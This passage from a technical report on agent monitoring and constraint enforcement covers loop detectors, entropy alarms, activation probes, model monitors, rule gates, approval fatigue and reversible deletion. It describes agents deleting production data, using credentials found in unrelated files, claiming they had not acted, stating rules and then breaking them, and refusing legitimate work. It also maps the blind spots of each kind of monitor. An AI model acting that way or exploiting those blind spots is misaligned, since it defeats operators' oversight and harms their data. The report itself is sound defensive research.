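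Hadeliya and colleagues also separated immediate refusals from delayed ones, in which the agent calls at least one tool before refusing. Only a small share of refusals were delayed, but the share grew with longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. By the time it refuses, the agent may already have collected private information or changed an account. An agent that abandons a legitimate job because of a false block may also have acted already. The operator then has to find out what the agent completed, and the agent's closing message may be wrong about that as well as about the block.

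## Detecting degradation from outside the model

An operator cannot rely on an agent to report that its own reasoning has got worse, so developers have built detectors that run alongside the agent. They use four kinds of evidence: the agent's actions, the statistics of the text it writes, its internal activations, and a second model's assessment of the agent's recent steps.

| Detector | Input | Computation | Output | Main blind spot |
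|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules | Log of actions and results | Counts steps or looks for repeats | An alarm or a halt | A wrong action that happens once |
| Token statistics | Tokens, or the model's probabilities for them | Measures repetition or uncertainty | An alarm above a threshold | Confident errors in varied wording |
| Probes | Internal activations | Combines them in a weighted sum | A probability of degradation | Faults missing from the training labels |
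| Second model | Text of recent steps | Judges the text as a reader would | A label, with a reason | Facts and rules missing from that text |

### Rules on behaviour

The crudest rule is a limit on the number of steps. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* explains that LangGraph, a framework for building agents, raises an error when a run reaches this limit. The limit counts "super-steps", the term in LangChain's *Graph API* for rounds in which an agent's functions pass messages to one another. Khan and Khan give the default as 25. LangChain's troubleshooting page warns that a complex agent can reach the default without any fault, and its example raises the limit to 1,000. The maintenance agent needs several hundred steps, so its operator would have to raise the limit too. A loop that began at step 50 could then continue for hundreds of steps.

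Microsoft's *Termination* lists eleven built-in conditions for stopping a run in AutoGen, another agent framework. They depend on factors such as the number of messages, the tokens used, the time elapsed or a particular word in a message. None compares actions to find repeats. A developer can add a function that does, but AutoGen passes the function only the messages added since it was last called, so it must keep its own record of earlier actions. According to Microsoft's *AutoGen*, the framework will get no new features, and new users should start with its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework.

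OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, does check for repeats. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector* describes a check that is on by default and flags five patterns:

- the same action gives the same result at least four times;
- the same action leads to an error at least three times;
- the agent sends at least three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress;
- two pairs of actions and results alternate for at least six cycles;
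- errors about the context window keep recurring.

OpenHands checks for repeated actions by comparing the tool, the content of the action and the thought the agent wrote with it, so an agent that repeats a query but explains it differently each time may go undetected. The detector also ignores everything before the latest user message, so the count restarts if a user tells a looping agent to continue. The check can also stop useful work. The maintenance agent might ask four times whether a long backup has finished and get the same answer each time, which fits the first pattern.

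OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, describes a detector for repeated tool calls in *Doom Loop Detection*. By default, the detector treats two calls as the same when all their inputs match. Developers can change that definition and exempt tools that can be called repeatedly without harm. They can also choose whether the detector only records a loop, blocks the call or stops the run. Another option lets a stronger model take one turn before the cheaper one resumes.

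None of these rules would catch the maintenance agent's most serious mistake, because it needs to delete the production table only once.

### Token statistics

A model's uncertainty can rise without any visible change in what it writes, as the word-replacement experiments showed. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, used this as an alarm. Their system averages the entropy of the model's next-token predictions over a whole reply, giving H(t) for turn t, and triggers when the rise since the previous turn exceeds a threshold τ:

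H(t) - H(t - 1) > τ

When the alarm triggers, the model rewrites the user's messages up to that point as a single prompt. A fresh copy of the model answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from there. The researchers set each model's threshold using about 80 examples from a set of school mathematics problems. The thresholds ranged from 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.3 for GPT-4o.

Khalid and colleagues tested five models on conversations in which instructions arrive in pieces, following Laban and Hayashi's method. GPT-4o's average score was 75.6 with the resets, 51.4 without them, and 79.2 when it received everything in one message. But the resets appear too rare to explain the full 24-point gain. GPT-4o had one reset for about every 51 pieces of instruction, and each question contained about six pieces, so only about 12% of questions involved a reset. Even if every reset had turned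 a complete failure into a success, the average would have risen by only about 12 points. The figures without resets came from Laban and Hayashi's paper, so other differences between the two experiments probably account for part of the gain.

On tasks that required function calls, Llama 3.1 8B gained 12.5 percentage points when entropy alarms triggered the resets, 8.5 with a reset every five pieces and 4.5 with resets at random. The entropy alarms also used the fewest resets. This suggests that their timing helped, although the test had only 50 questions. On database queries, the gain was 40 points with entropy alarms and 26 with fixed resets, but the alarms triggered more than twice as many resets, so timing alone may not explain the difference.

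The detector needs the model's token probabilities, which a provider may not supply in full. OpenAI's service gave Khalid and colleagues probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which made the entropy estimates less precise. The reset could also create new problems in a long job because it keeps only the user's messages. The maintenance agent would lose its record of which tables it had already emptied.

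Entropy is also a poor guide to how a long run will end. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared three families of uncertainty measure throughout the runs of agents doing extended research. It found them of limited use for predicting failure before the end of a run, because agents often abandoned one line of search for another. Low confidence in an abandoned line gives the operator little information about the final answer.

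Other detectors look for text that repeats at regular intervals. Khan and Khan describe one called SpecRA, which applies a randomised fast Fourier transform to the tokens. A Fourier transform breaks a sequence into frequencies, so text that repeats every 20 tokens produces a peak at the matching frequency. The computation grows in proportion to n log n for n tokens, so it is fast enough to run during generation.

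Simpler checks compare tokens directly. The detector in *ShortOPD* (2026), a paper on repairing models after compression, takes the last 512 tokens and compares each one with the token p positions earlier, for every p from 1 to 10. If nearly all match for some p, the output is stuck in a cycle of p tokens. The comparison works even if the output stops halfway through a cycle. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) instead looks for a ten-token string that appears three times within 100 tokens at equal intervals.

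Small variations can defeat these checks. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a loop in which the same phrase recurs on every line but the line number changes. A detector that requires exact cycles misses this loop, but a separate check for repeated phrases catches it. That looser check could flag the maintenance agent for legitimately writing that it has checked table 1, table 2 and table 3. A detector that tests only cycles of up to ten tokens will miss an agent that repeats a whole paragraph.

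### Probes on internal activations

A probe can use information that never reaches the text. Khan and Khan's probes for Gemma 4 E4B used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability:

P(degraded | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w · x + b)))

Here x is a list of 2,560 numbers, the activations of one layer averaged over the last ten tokens the model wrote. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the sum w · x + b is 0, the probability is 0.5. Khan and Khan's probe raised an alarm when the probability exceeded 0.55, which corresponds to a sum of about 0.2. The probe used activations the model had already computed, so it added no measurable running time.

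The best probe's AUROC of 0.840 came from 25 on-track steps and 10 degraded ones. A probe with 2,560 weights can memorise 35 examples, and the probes at all four layers separated the training examples perfectly. In a second dataset, only 3 of 32 steps were degraded, too few to calculate an AUROC on held-out examples.

The labels were also only proxies for degradation. Khan and Khan had Gemma itself label the steps, then trained the probe to reproduce those labels. A high score therefore shows that the probe matched Gemma's labels, which may have been wrong. If Gemma misses a type of degradation, the probe has no examples of it to learn from.

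Larger experiments have used the final result of a run as the label instead. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether three small models would fail at a crafting game and a simulated shop, with 800 runs for each combination of model and environment. The probes predicted failure better than a simple behavioural monitor in the first round, before there was much behaviour to observe.

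Ruan and colleagues then used the probes to check each run during its first six rounds and stopped the runs rated likely to fail. When they allowed the system to stop at most about 10% of the runs that would have succeeded, it generated up to 60% fewer tokens in the game and 55% fewer in the shop.

False stops accumulate when a system checks a run repeatedly. If each of two checks wrongly stops 2% of good runs, together they stop between 2% and 4%, depending on how many of the same runs they stop. Over hundreds of checks, false stops can compound as an agent's own errors do, so Ruan and colleagues set the limit on false stops for the whole run.

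*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the step at which a finished run went wrong. Models performed poorly when asked directly to identify it, so the researchers trained probes to score each step from the activations at its final token. This could help investigators after an accident, but only if they have access to the activations, which companies that run closed models rarely provide.

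### A second model as monitor

A second model can monitor an agent by reading only text. In Khan and Khan's experiments, the monitor read the agent's three latest steps after every second step. It labelled the agent "on track", "looping", "drifting" or "stuck", gave a one-sentence reason, and added advice if it judged that the agent needed any. The harness inserted the advice into the agent's context. The agent and the monitor both used Gemma, so the monitor could repeat the agent's misunderstandings.

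The first test used a single task, a discussion of the liar paradox, which has no settled answer and invites circular argument. Khan and Khan measured repetition as the proportion of distinct words in two consecutive steps that appeared in both. The monitor reduced repetition by 52% and 62% in two sessions and added about 11% to the running time.

They then compared the monitor with a probe on six tasks, with three runs of each under each condition. Effect sizes are differences in average score divided by the standard deviation:

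| Task | Effect of model-based monitor on quality | Effect of probe on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | -0.82 | -0.82 |
| Startup design | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Consciousness | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Database decision | -0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.47 |

The cut in repetition did not carry over. Across the six tasks, the model-based monitor had almost no average effect on repetition (+0.01), while the probe reduced it by 0.65 standard deviations. The probe's results varied so much between tasks that its lead over the monitor may be due to chance. The probe was also trained on tasks from the same set.

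Khan and Khan conclude that monitors help on circular or open-ended tasks and have neutral or negative effects on structured ones, such as choosing a database. Their results for individual tasks give this little support. Both monitors improved algorithm design, a structured task, and worsened the ship of Theseus discussion, a circular one. The paper reports average effects on structured tasks of -0.29 for the model-based monitor and 0.00 for the probe, but its own figures for those tasks average about -0.03 and +0.37.

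Gemma graded its own work in these tests, and runs in which a monitor never intervened sometimes scored higher than runs without one. The higher scores look more like random variation or biased grading than an effect of monitoring. The study shows that both designs can run alongside an agent, but not which detects degradation better. For now, operators have a firmer basis for choosing between them if they compare what each requires. The probe needs access to activations and new training for each model, while the second model needs extra computation but can explain its alarm.

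### Task difficulty mistaken for a failing run

High scores for predicting failure can be misleading even when the sample is large. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens during each run and gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% chance. Its AUROC is 0.90 across all 20 runs but 0.50 within either task, because every attempt at the same task gets the same prediction.

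Such a predictor, like Hathidara's trained agent on household tasks, separates hard tasks from easy ones but not failing runs from sound ones. Separating failing runs from sound ones is much closer to detecting degradation. To measure this ability, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated AUROC using only pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task.

In the collections for which they calculated the share, over 99.93% of the comparisons behind the ordinary AUROC involved different tasks or models. Monitors that scored well on the ordinary measure mostly failed the stricter test:

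- A monitor called EarlyEval had an ordinary AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but exactly 0.50 within tasks. After five steps, its score within tasks was still only 0.45 to 0.52.
- Automata, which models a run as a sequence of states, scored 0.806 on complete runs in the researchers' reconstruction. After one turn, its AUROC within tasks was 0.507.
- Probes on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, averaged 0.513 and 0.509 within tasks over the first ten turns.

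The probe tests used ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks. Laguna had enough runs to rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or higher, but not a weaker signal. The activations did contain other information, including the run's length so far and its software project. A probe can use this information to recognise a hard task without detecting anything wrong with the run.

These results cast doubt on the early signal that Ruan and colleagues found. They kept each task out of the data used to train the probe that scored it, but a probe can still detect that an unfamiliar task is hard. However, the two studies used very different models. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were easier to predict in weaker models. Among 17 models, the AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. Ruan and colleagues' models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, so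 their probes may have detected real signs of failure that stronger agents don't show.

Detection also improved as runs went on. With older Llama models, the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. A monitor might do even better by step 200 of the maintenance job, but most of these tests stopped at 20 turns.

Some evaluations overstate early detection by using information that a live monitor could not have. Automata's AUROC was 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of work. Nobody knows when a live run is a quarter finished, and a run's length helps predict whether it will fail.

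Training on final results also mislabels sound steps. If a run fails because of an error at step 200, labelling the whole run a failure teaches the monitor that the 199 sound steps before it were bad. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) avoids this by training its monitor on the first critical error that the agent did not correct and treating every earlier step as valid. The method uses only observable steps, so it also works for closed models.

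However, even a perfect predictor of failure would miss some dangerous runs. The maintenance agent can break a rule during its cleanup and still finish the task and pass every test of the result.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose agents take 10,000 steps, of which 1% are degraded. A monitor catches 80% of the degraded steps and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones.

| | Degraded steps | Sound steps | Total |
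|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are real, or about 14%. In general, if a share d of steps is degraded, the monitor catches a share r of those and raises false alarms on a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

rd / (rd + f(1 - d))

The rate of false alarms matters most when degradation is rare. If the monitor caught all 100 degraded steps instead of 80, the share of alarms that were real would rise only to about 17%. To make half the alarms real while still catching 80% of degraded steps, the operator would need to cut false alarms from 5% of sound steps to about 0.8%.

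A second monitor could check each alarm. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 64 real alarms and about 25 false ones would remain, so 72% would be real. It would also dismiss 16 degraded steps that the first monitor had caught. Two models that read the same text are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller.

### Whether to warn, restart or halt

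With 495 false alarms for every 80 real ones, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if responding to a real alarm prevents, on average, more than 495 / 80, or about 6.2, times the loss that responding to a false one causes.

| Response | Cost of each false alarm | Average saving needed from each real alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Warn a person, who spends two minutes checking | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
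| Restart the job and repeat an hour's work | 1 hour | 6.2 hours |
| Halt the job until morning | 10 hours | 62 hours |

In the earlier example, preventing the agent from wrongly deleting the production database saves 200 hours, but most degraded steps are less harmful, such as repeating a query. If one real alarm in 50 prevents the deletion and the others save nothing, the average saving is four hours. That is enough to justify warning a person, but not restarting or halting the agent at every alarm. The right response also depends on what the agent is about to do, so the same alarm may justify a halt before a delete command but only a log entry before a file listing.

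Halting at the first alarm would stop almost every long job, even when the agent's reasoning is sound. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor raises about 15 false alarms in 300 sound steps. If false alarms were independent, the chance of finishing without one would be about 1 in 5 million. The operator could require several alarms in a row before halting, which works for catching loops but is too late to prevent a single bad deletion.

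Warnings also have drawbacks. Checking 575 alarms at two minutes each takes a person about 19 hours, and someone who finds nothing wrong six times out of seven may stop looking carefully. The harness can warn the agent instead, but this can disrupt a run that was going well. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study in which a model predicted failures well in recorded runs but lowered the success rate when it was used to interrupt live ones.

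Restarting suits degradation caused by the context, because it removes the accumulated mistakes and irrelevant text. In one study, a system called FailFast-RestartSmart cut token use by 15% to 20% by restarting unpromising runs. It ignored alarms in the first 20 steps and used information about progress on software tests. But restarting the maintenance agent does not restore the tables it has deleted, and a harness that produces faulty summaries will produce them again in the new run.

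Stopping runs early did not measurably help when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs of Laguna under fixed token budgets. Choosing tasks by their estimated difficulty and token use worked well, but adding a monitor that stopped runs after five turns lowered the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2 out of 250, which is indistinguishable from no effect. For early stopping to help, the monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, whereas early monitors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

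Those thresholds apply when the goal is to save computation. An operator who wants to prevent an irreversible deletion may accept many more false stops, and so could use a weaker monitor. But a monitor at 0.50 is no better than stopping runs at random.

### Slow drift, new instructions and fluent errors

Some degradation is too gradual to raise an alarm. ERGO's threshold for Phi-4 is a rise in entropy of 0.1 from one turn to the next, so an agent whose entropy rises by 0.04 every turn never triggers it, even though the total rise after 20 turns is 0.8. A monitoring model that reads only the three latest steps can also miss gradual change. The maintenance agent could move from deleting old staging data to deleting old backups, and then to deleting anything large, while each step looks like a reasonable continuation of the last. A monitor can catch slow drift by comparing the latest steps with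 the original task, or the latest entropy with its level early in the run.

But comparing the agent's actions with the original task creates false alarms when the user changes the instructions. If the user tells the maintenance agent to pause the cleanup and export some logs, a monitor that has only the first request may flag the export as drift. The monitor therefore needs every later instruction from the user. The harness should label each instruction with its sender so that the monitor can distinguish the user's changes from prompt injections.

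OpenHands' detector partly avoids the problem by starting afresh after each user message, but it then no longer counts earlier repeats. ERGO's resets may make the problem worse, because the model combines all the user's messages into one prompt and could include an instruction that the user has since withdrawn.

All four kinds of detector struggle most with fluent text that is wrong, such as the maintenance agent's false note that a production database is on staging. The agent repeats no action, so the behaviour rules do not flag it, and its entropy may stay low, as with other natural mistakes. A probe could detect the error only if it had been trained on similar errors, and the tests within tasks suggest that such signals are weak in strong models.

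A second model that reads only the agent's notes has the same weakness as a self-check. It could catch the error if the harness also gave it the current server listing, but a simple script that compared the database name with the listing before each deletion would also catch it.

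## How operators enforce constraints and check that they hold

A constraint is safest when its enforcement does not depend on how well the model is reasoning. If the production server rejects the maintenance agent's login, the agent cannot delete the production tables even if it has lost track of the ban or confused two databases. If the ban exists only as text in the context, either error can lead the agent to delete them.

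A single barrier of this kind is rarely enough to enforce a constraint, so operators place several between the agent's command and a permanent loss. Suppose the maintenance agent, at step 300, issues a command to delete a table from a database it treats as staging.

| Layer | What happens to the command | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The production server rejects the agent's login | The agent finds another login |
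| Target check | The harness asks the server for its name and the age of the data | The operator's list of permitted databases is out of date |
| Rule-based gate | Software compares the command with written rules | Nobody wrote a rule for this case |
| Review | A person or a second model allows or blocks it | The reviewer approves out of habit or misreads what the operator allowed |
| Reversible deletion | The server hides the table and erases it days later | Nobody notices in time |
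| Result check | The harness compares both servers with their earlier state | The damage has already happened |

### Credentials and target checks

The maintenance agent's login should let it delete tables on staging and do nothing on production. This protects production only if the agent cannot find another login. The PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file, and the security company Zenity Labs points out that no attacker had influenced the agent. Operators therefore also need to keep production tokens out of every place the agent can read.

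A sandbox adds protection, but Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. The maintenance agent needs network access to reach staging, so its operator has to open that one route and keep the others closed.

Credentials can't enforce every rule. A login that permits deletions on staging usually permits deleting tables of any age, so the 90-day limit needs a separate check. Before the command runs, the harness can query the server for its name, whether the table exists and the date of the table's newest record. It can then compare the results with a list of permitted databases that the operator wrote before the job.

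Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a weaker check on a simulated airline booking system. The harness blocked any change to a record that the agent had not read in the current session. Of the 90 changes it blocked, 70 were wrong according to the reference solutions, and the task required the other 20. Reading a record also doesn't prove that the agent understood it. The maintenance agent could open a production table, mistake it for a staging one and still pass the check.

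### Rules in a permission gate

A rule-based permission gate compares each proposed action with written rules, using ordinary software instead of a language model. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for such rules. In that language, a rule for the maintenance agent could look like this:

```
rule @protect_production
trigger DeleteTable
check !is_on_staging
enforce stop
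end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here an attempt to delete a table. The exclamation mark in the check means "not", so the harness stops the run if the database is not on staging. The last part of the rule sets this response, which could instead be to ask a person, make the model reconsider or run a substitute action. The operator still has to supply the code behind `is_on_staging`, and the rule won't protect the database if that code is wrong.

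For agents that write code, evaluating a condition took about 3 milliseconds, and runs averaged 25 seconds. The researchers gave these agents 25 kinds of risky programming request, 30 of each. The agents tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 attempts, or 79%. The paper's claim of over 90% is consistent with these counts if one excludes 58 programs that turned out not to contain the flaw in question. On inspection, the researchers also judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless.

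These results show little about deletion, because the agent refused all 30 requests to delete sensitive files, so the rule against deleting them was never needed. Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. These flagged 87% of risky code in unseen cases, but some rules against deleting critical files covered only the files named in the examples.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a newer engine that turns a company's written policy into rules. A language model proposes the rules before deployment, and plain software then enforces them without consulting a model. Each rule records the tools it guards, a condition and the policy sentence it came from. It also has one of two types, which differ when a fact is missing:

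- A "forbidden" rule blocks an action while its condition holds. "Block deletion if the database is on production" lets the command through if the harness couldn't find out where the database is.
- A "precondition" rule blocks an action until its condition holds. "Block deletion until the server listing shows the database on staging" stops the same command.

An operator who wants to protect production should therefore write the ban as a precondition.

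The gate uses only tool results and the user's own messages as evidence, so an agent can't authorise a deletion by writing that the user approved it. Each approval covers one attempt, so if the delete command fails, the agent has to ask again before it retries.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate with Gemma 4 26B as a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. Without the gate, 234 of the 353 calls that changed a record (66.3%) broke the policy. With it, 3 of 116 did (2.6%). The agent made almost as many permitted changes with the gate as without it (113 against 119), so violations did not fall because legitimate work had stopped. Under a looser reading of the policy's confirmation requirement, the airline's violation rate without the gate was 36.8%. In a simulated shop, the gate reduced the violation rate from 30.8% to 6.9%. All three researchers work at Corners, the company behind the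 engine.

### Faulty and missing rules

A gate enforces a rule even when the rule is faulty. Of the 79 rules that the language model proposed from the airline policy, 29 (37%) could not work as written, and neither could 7 of the 53 for the shop. One shop rule came from a sentence that required staff to authenticate the customer first. It blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools needed to do that. Yu and colleagues find such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools, but two rules that each pass this check can still block each other.

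Other faults appear only in use. One policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the policy allowed them. To catch such rules, Yu and colleagues replay recorded runs that succeeded without a gate and count how often each rule would have interfered. This rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

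Rules written by people need the same testing. Reddy and colleagues wrote gates for the airline's policy, and the one for baggage allowances was right about only 2 of the 42 changes it blocked, while the one for cancellations was right about all 161. With four gates in place, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, because the gates blocked forbidden changes that would have made tasks fail. The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of this benefit. These gates let an action through if their own code crashes, but gates that guard production data should block it.

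*ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. It recommends measuring which rules the test cases exercise, having independent people write scenarios, and running mutation tests, in which a tester deliberately breaks a rule and checks that at least one test fails.

Even a correct rule can block too much. Yu and colleagues tightened one rule for an agent in a simulated chat workspace so that the agent could act only on targets the user had named. This stopped every attack that had previously succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The same restriction would block the maintenance agent's ordinary work, since it finds old tables by listing them and its operator names none of them. Its rule has to use properties that software can look up, such as the server and the date.

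Rules that match text patterns in a command can miss an operation inside a script, just as Claude Code's file-reading rules can miss a Python script that opens the file. *ActPlane* (2026) uses such cases to compare pattern rules, as used in Claude Code hooks and Codex approval policies, with operating-system rules, which apply whichever program requests the operation. However, when a database is on another machine, the local operating system detects only a network message, so the database server's own permissions have to provide the protection.

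A gate cannot decide cases that its rules leave ambiguous. "Delete old data" does not specify whether a table created last year and edited yesterday counts as old. The operator has to define "old" in advance, or the harness has to pass the question to a reviewer.

### SafeHarness: keeping the constraint outside the conversation

*SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on a robot arm. A language model had to write code that moved an object without touching an obstacle. Although the prompt forbade contact and the model discussed the obstacle in its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra avoided the obstacle in only 34.4% of simulated episodes. It completed the task in 50.0%.

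The SafeHarness software measures the obstacle's position and stores it outside the conversation. The model proposes a route as a series of points. If the route passes within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, separate software rejects the route and the model plans again. The software repeats this check before every movement, so the constraint still applies after hundreds of steps. Another component chooses a side from which the robot arm can safely grasp or release the object.

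With this harness, Astra avoided the obstacle in 91.9% of episodes and completed the task in 81.2%. It did both in 78.1%, up from 18.8%. Each figure comes from 320 episodes. The harness also helps plan routes and grasps, which probably explains some of the gain, and the study does not separate this from the effect of storing the constraint elsewhere. Nor does it test whether collisions became more common as the conversation grew, although Xu and colleagues cite the growing context as one reason for the design.

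For the maintenance agent, the equivalent is a list of permitted staging databases that the harness stores and checks before every delete command. When the harness rejects a command, it should return the reason so that the agent can choose another target. An earlier robot safety filter could block or adjust a movement but could not propose a new route. It improved results on three groups of tasks but lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3% on the longest tasks, which had two goals each.

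### Approval by a person

When a command needs a judgement that rules cannot make, the harness can prompt a person to decide. Claude Code has six permission modes, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual mode prompts the user, auto mode has a model review the action, and `bypassPermissions` skips the prompts. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. A project's own settings files cannot turn on `bypassPermissions`, so downloading a project does not remove the prompts. Codex has similar settings called Auto-review and Full Access. When GPT-5.6 deleted users' home folders, they were typically running Codex with Full Access and no sandbox.

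Frequent approval requests make people careless, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are safe, so this rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands.

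Anthropic also commissioned a direct test. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked to 943, or 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an operator would. That might explain a poor catch rate throughout, but it doesn't easily explain why the rate fell as the prompts accumulated. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it did not publish how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this test.

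Fatigue also leads people to switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode. The maintenance agent's operator would do better to approve one list of tables at the start and have the harness limit deletions to that list, because a person can read one list carefully but probably not 200 separate prompts.

### Approval by a model

Auto mode's classifier is itself a language model. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the tool results from it, so a mistaken argument from the agent cannot affect its decision. The classifier first flags suspicious actions in a quick pass, then reasons about only those in a slower one.

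Anthropic ran this system on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a job of 300 calls would have about one false block. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

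Because the classifier does not receive tool results, it is a poor substitute for a target check. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier cannot distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic has since added one piece of the missing information, the current state of the project, which the classifier now receives before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code.

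Auto mode did much worse in an independent test, according to a second-hand summary in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test used 128 scenarios about cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files, which are closer to the maintenance agent's work than ordinary coding is. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). The published rates imply that 51 of the misses never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows some actions, such as edits inside the project folder, without running it. The requests varied in how specific and risky they were, and Claude Opus labelled the actions with some human checking. Much of the gap between 17% and 81% may therefore come from differences in the test cases and in what counted as permission.

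In flagged sessions from real use, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. It appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, possibly to suit the job, so this is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference.

Review by a model also takes time. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system in which a model reads the dialogue before every change, and their simulations took 74% longer with it. Their own gate decides in microseconds. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic warns of a small effect on cost and delay, and still recommends isolated environments.

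Blocked agents can also get stuck. In one airline task, GPT-4o mini kept hitting the same gate and never found a permitted alternative. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves, and they are more likely to review them well if the other layers keep the number of requests small.

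### Reversible deletion and a check of the result

Delaying deletions on the server, as Railway now does, can save the data when a wrong command passes every check. The agent's login must not allow it to shorten the delay or reach the backups. The delay must also be longer than the operator normally takes to notice a loss. Railway's 48 hours would not help if the deletion happened on a Friday evening and nobody looked until Monday.

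Checking the result shortens that time. After each deletion, the harness compares both servers with a record made beforehand. Only the permitted table should be missing from staging, and production should still have every table, although customers will have changed the contents.

The agent's own report cannot replace this comparison. In the airline runs of Reddy and colleagues, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool returning an error. In *AgentAbstain*, some agents acted and then claimed they had not.

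### Logging and testing each constraint

To find out whether a constraint holds over many jobs, an operator has to log it separately from the others. Suppose that 50 cleanups produce this log:

| Constraint | Chances to break it | Attempts to break it | Blocked | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive each table before deleting it | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Never change production | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

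Overall, the agent tried to break a rule on 12 of 1,004 occasions (1.2%), but it tried to change production on half the occasions when it could have. The overall rate doesn't show this, and neither would a log of only executed violations, because the gate stopped both attempts. Separate entries matter most when an agent's compliance with requirements differs from its compliance with prohibitions, as it did for Mistral Large 3 in Gamage's test.

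Ordinary work may never test a prohibition that rarely applies. The operator can test it without risk by copying the agent's context after a compaction and asking the copy to do something the rule forbids, such as a deletion. The copy's delete tool records the call without deleting anything. The harness then discards the copy so the test doesn't remind the working agent of a rule it had lost.

Operators need to test what an agent does as well as ask it to recite its rules, since Xu and colleagues describe agents that restate a safety constraint and then violate it. The tests should pair each forbidden request with a permitted counterpart, such as deleting an old staging table, to reveal needless refusals. Even if an agent passes 100 independent tests, its true violation rate could be as high as about 3%.

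Operators should run these tests with the gate to check whether the whole system protects production. They should also run them without it to see how often the agent relies on the gate, and so how much damage a fault in the gate would allow.

### Monitoring a sequence of actions

Several permitted actions can together produce a result the operator would have refused. The maintenance agent might move a table's backups to staging, rename them and later delete them as old staging data. A gate that checks each command separately could allow all three steps.

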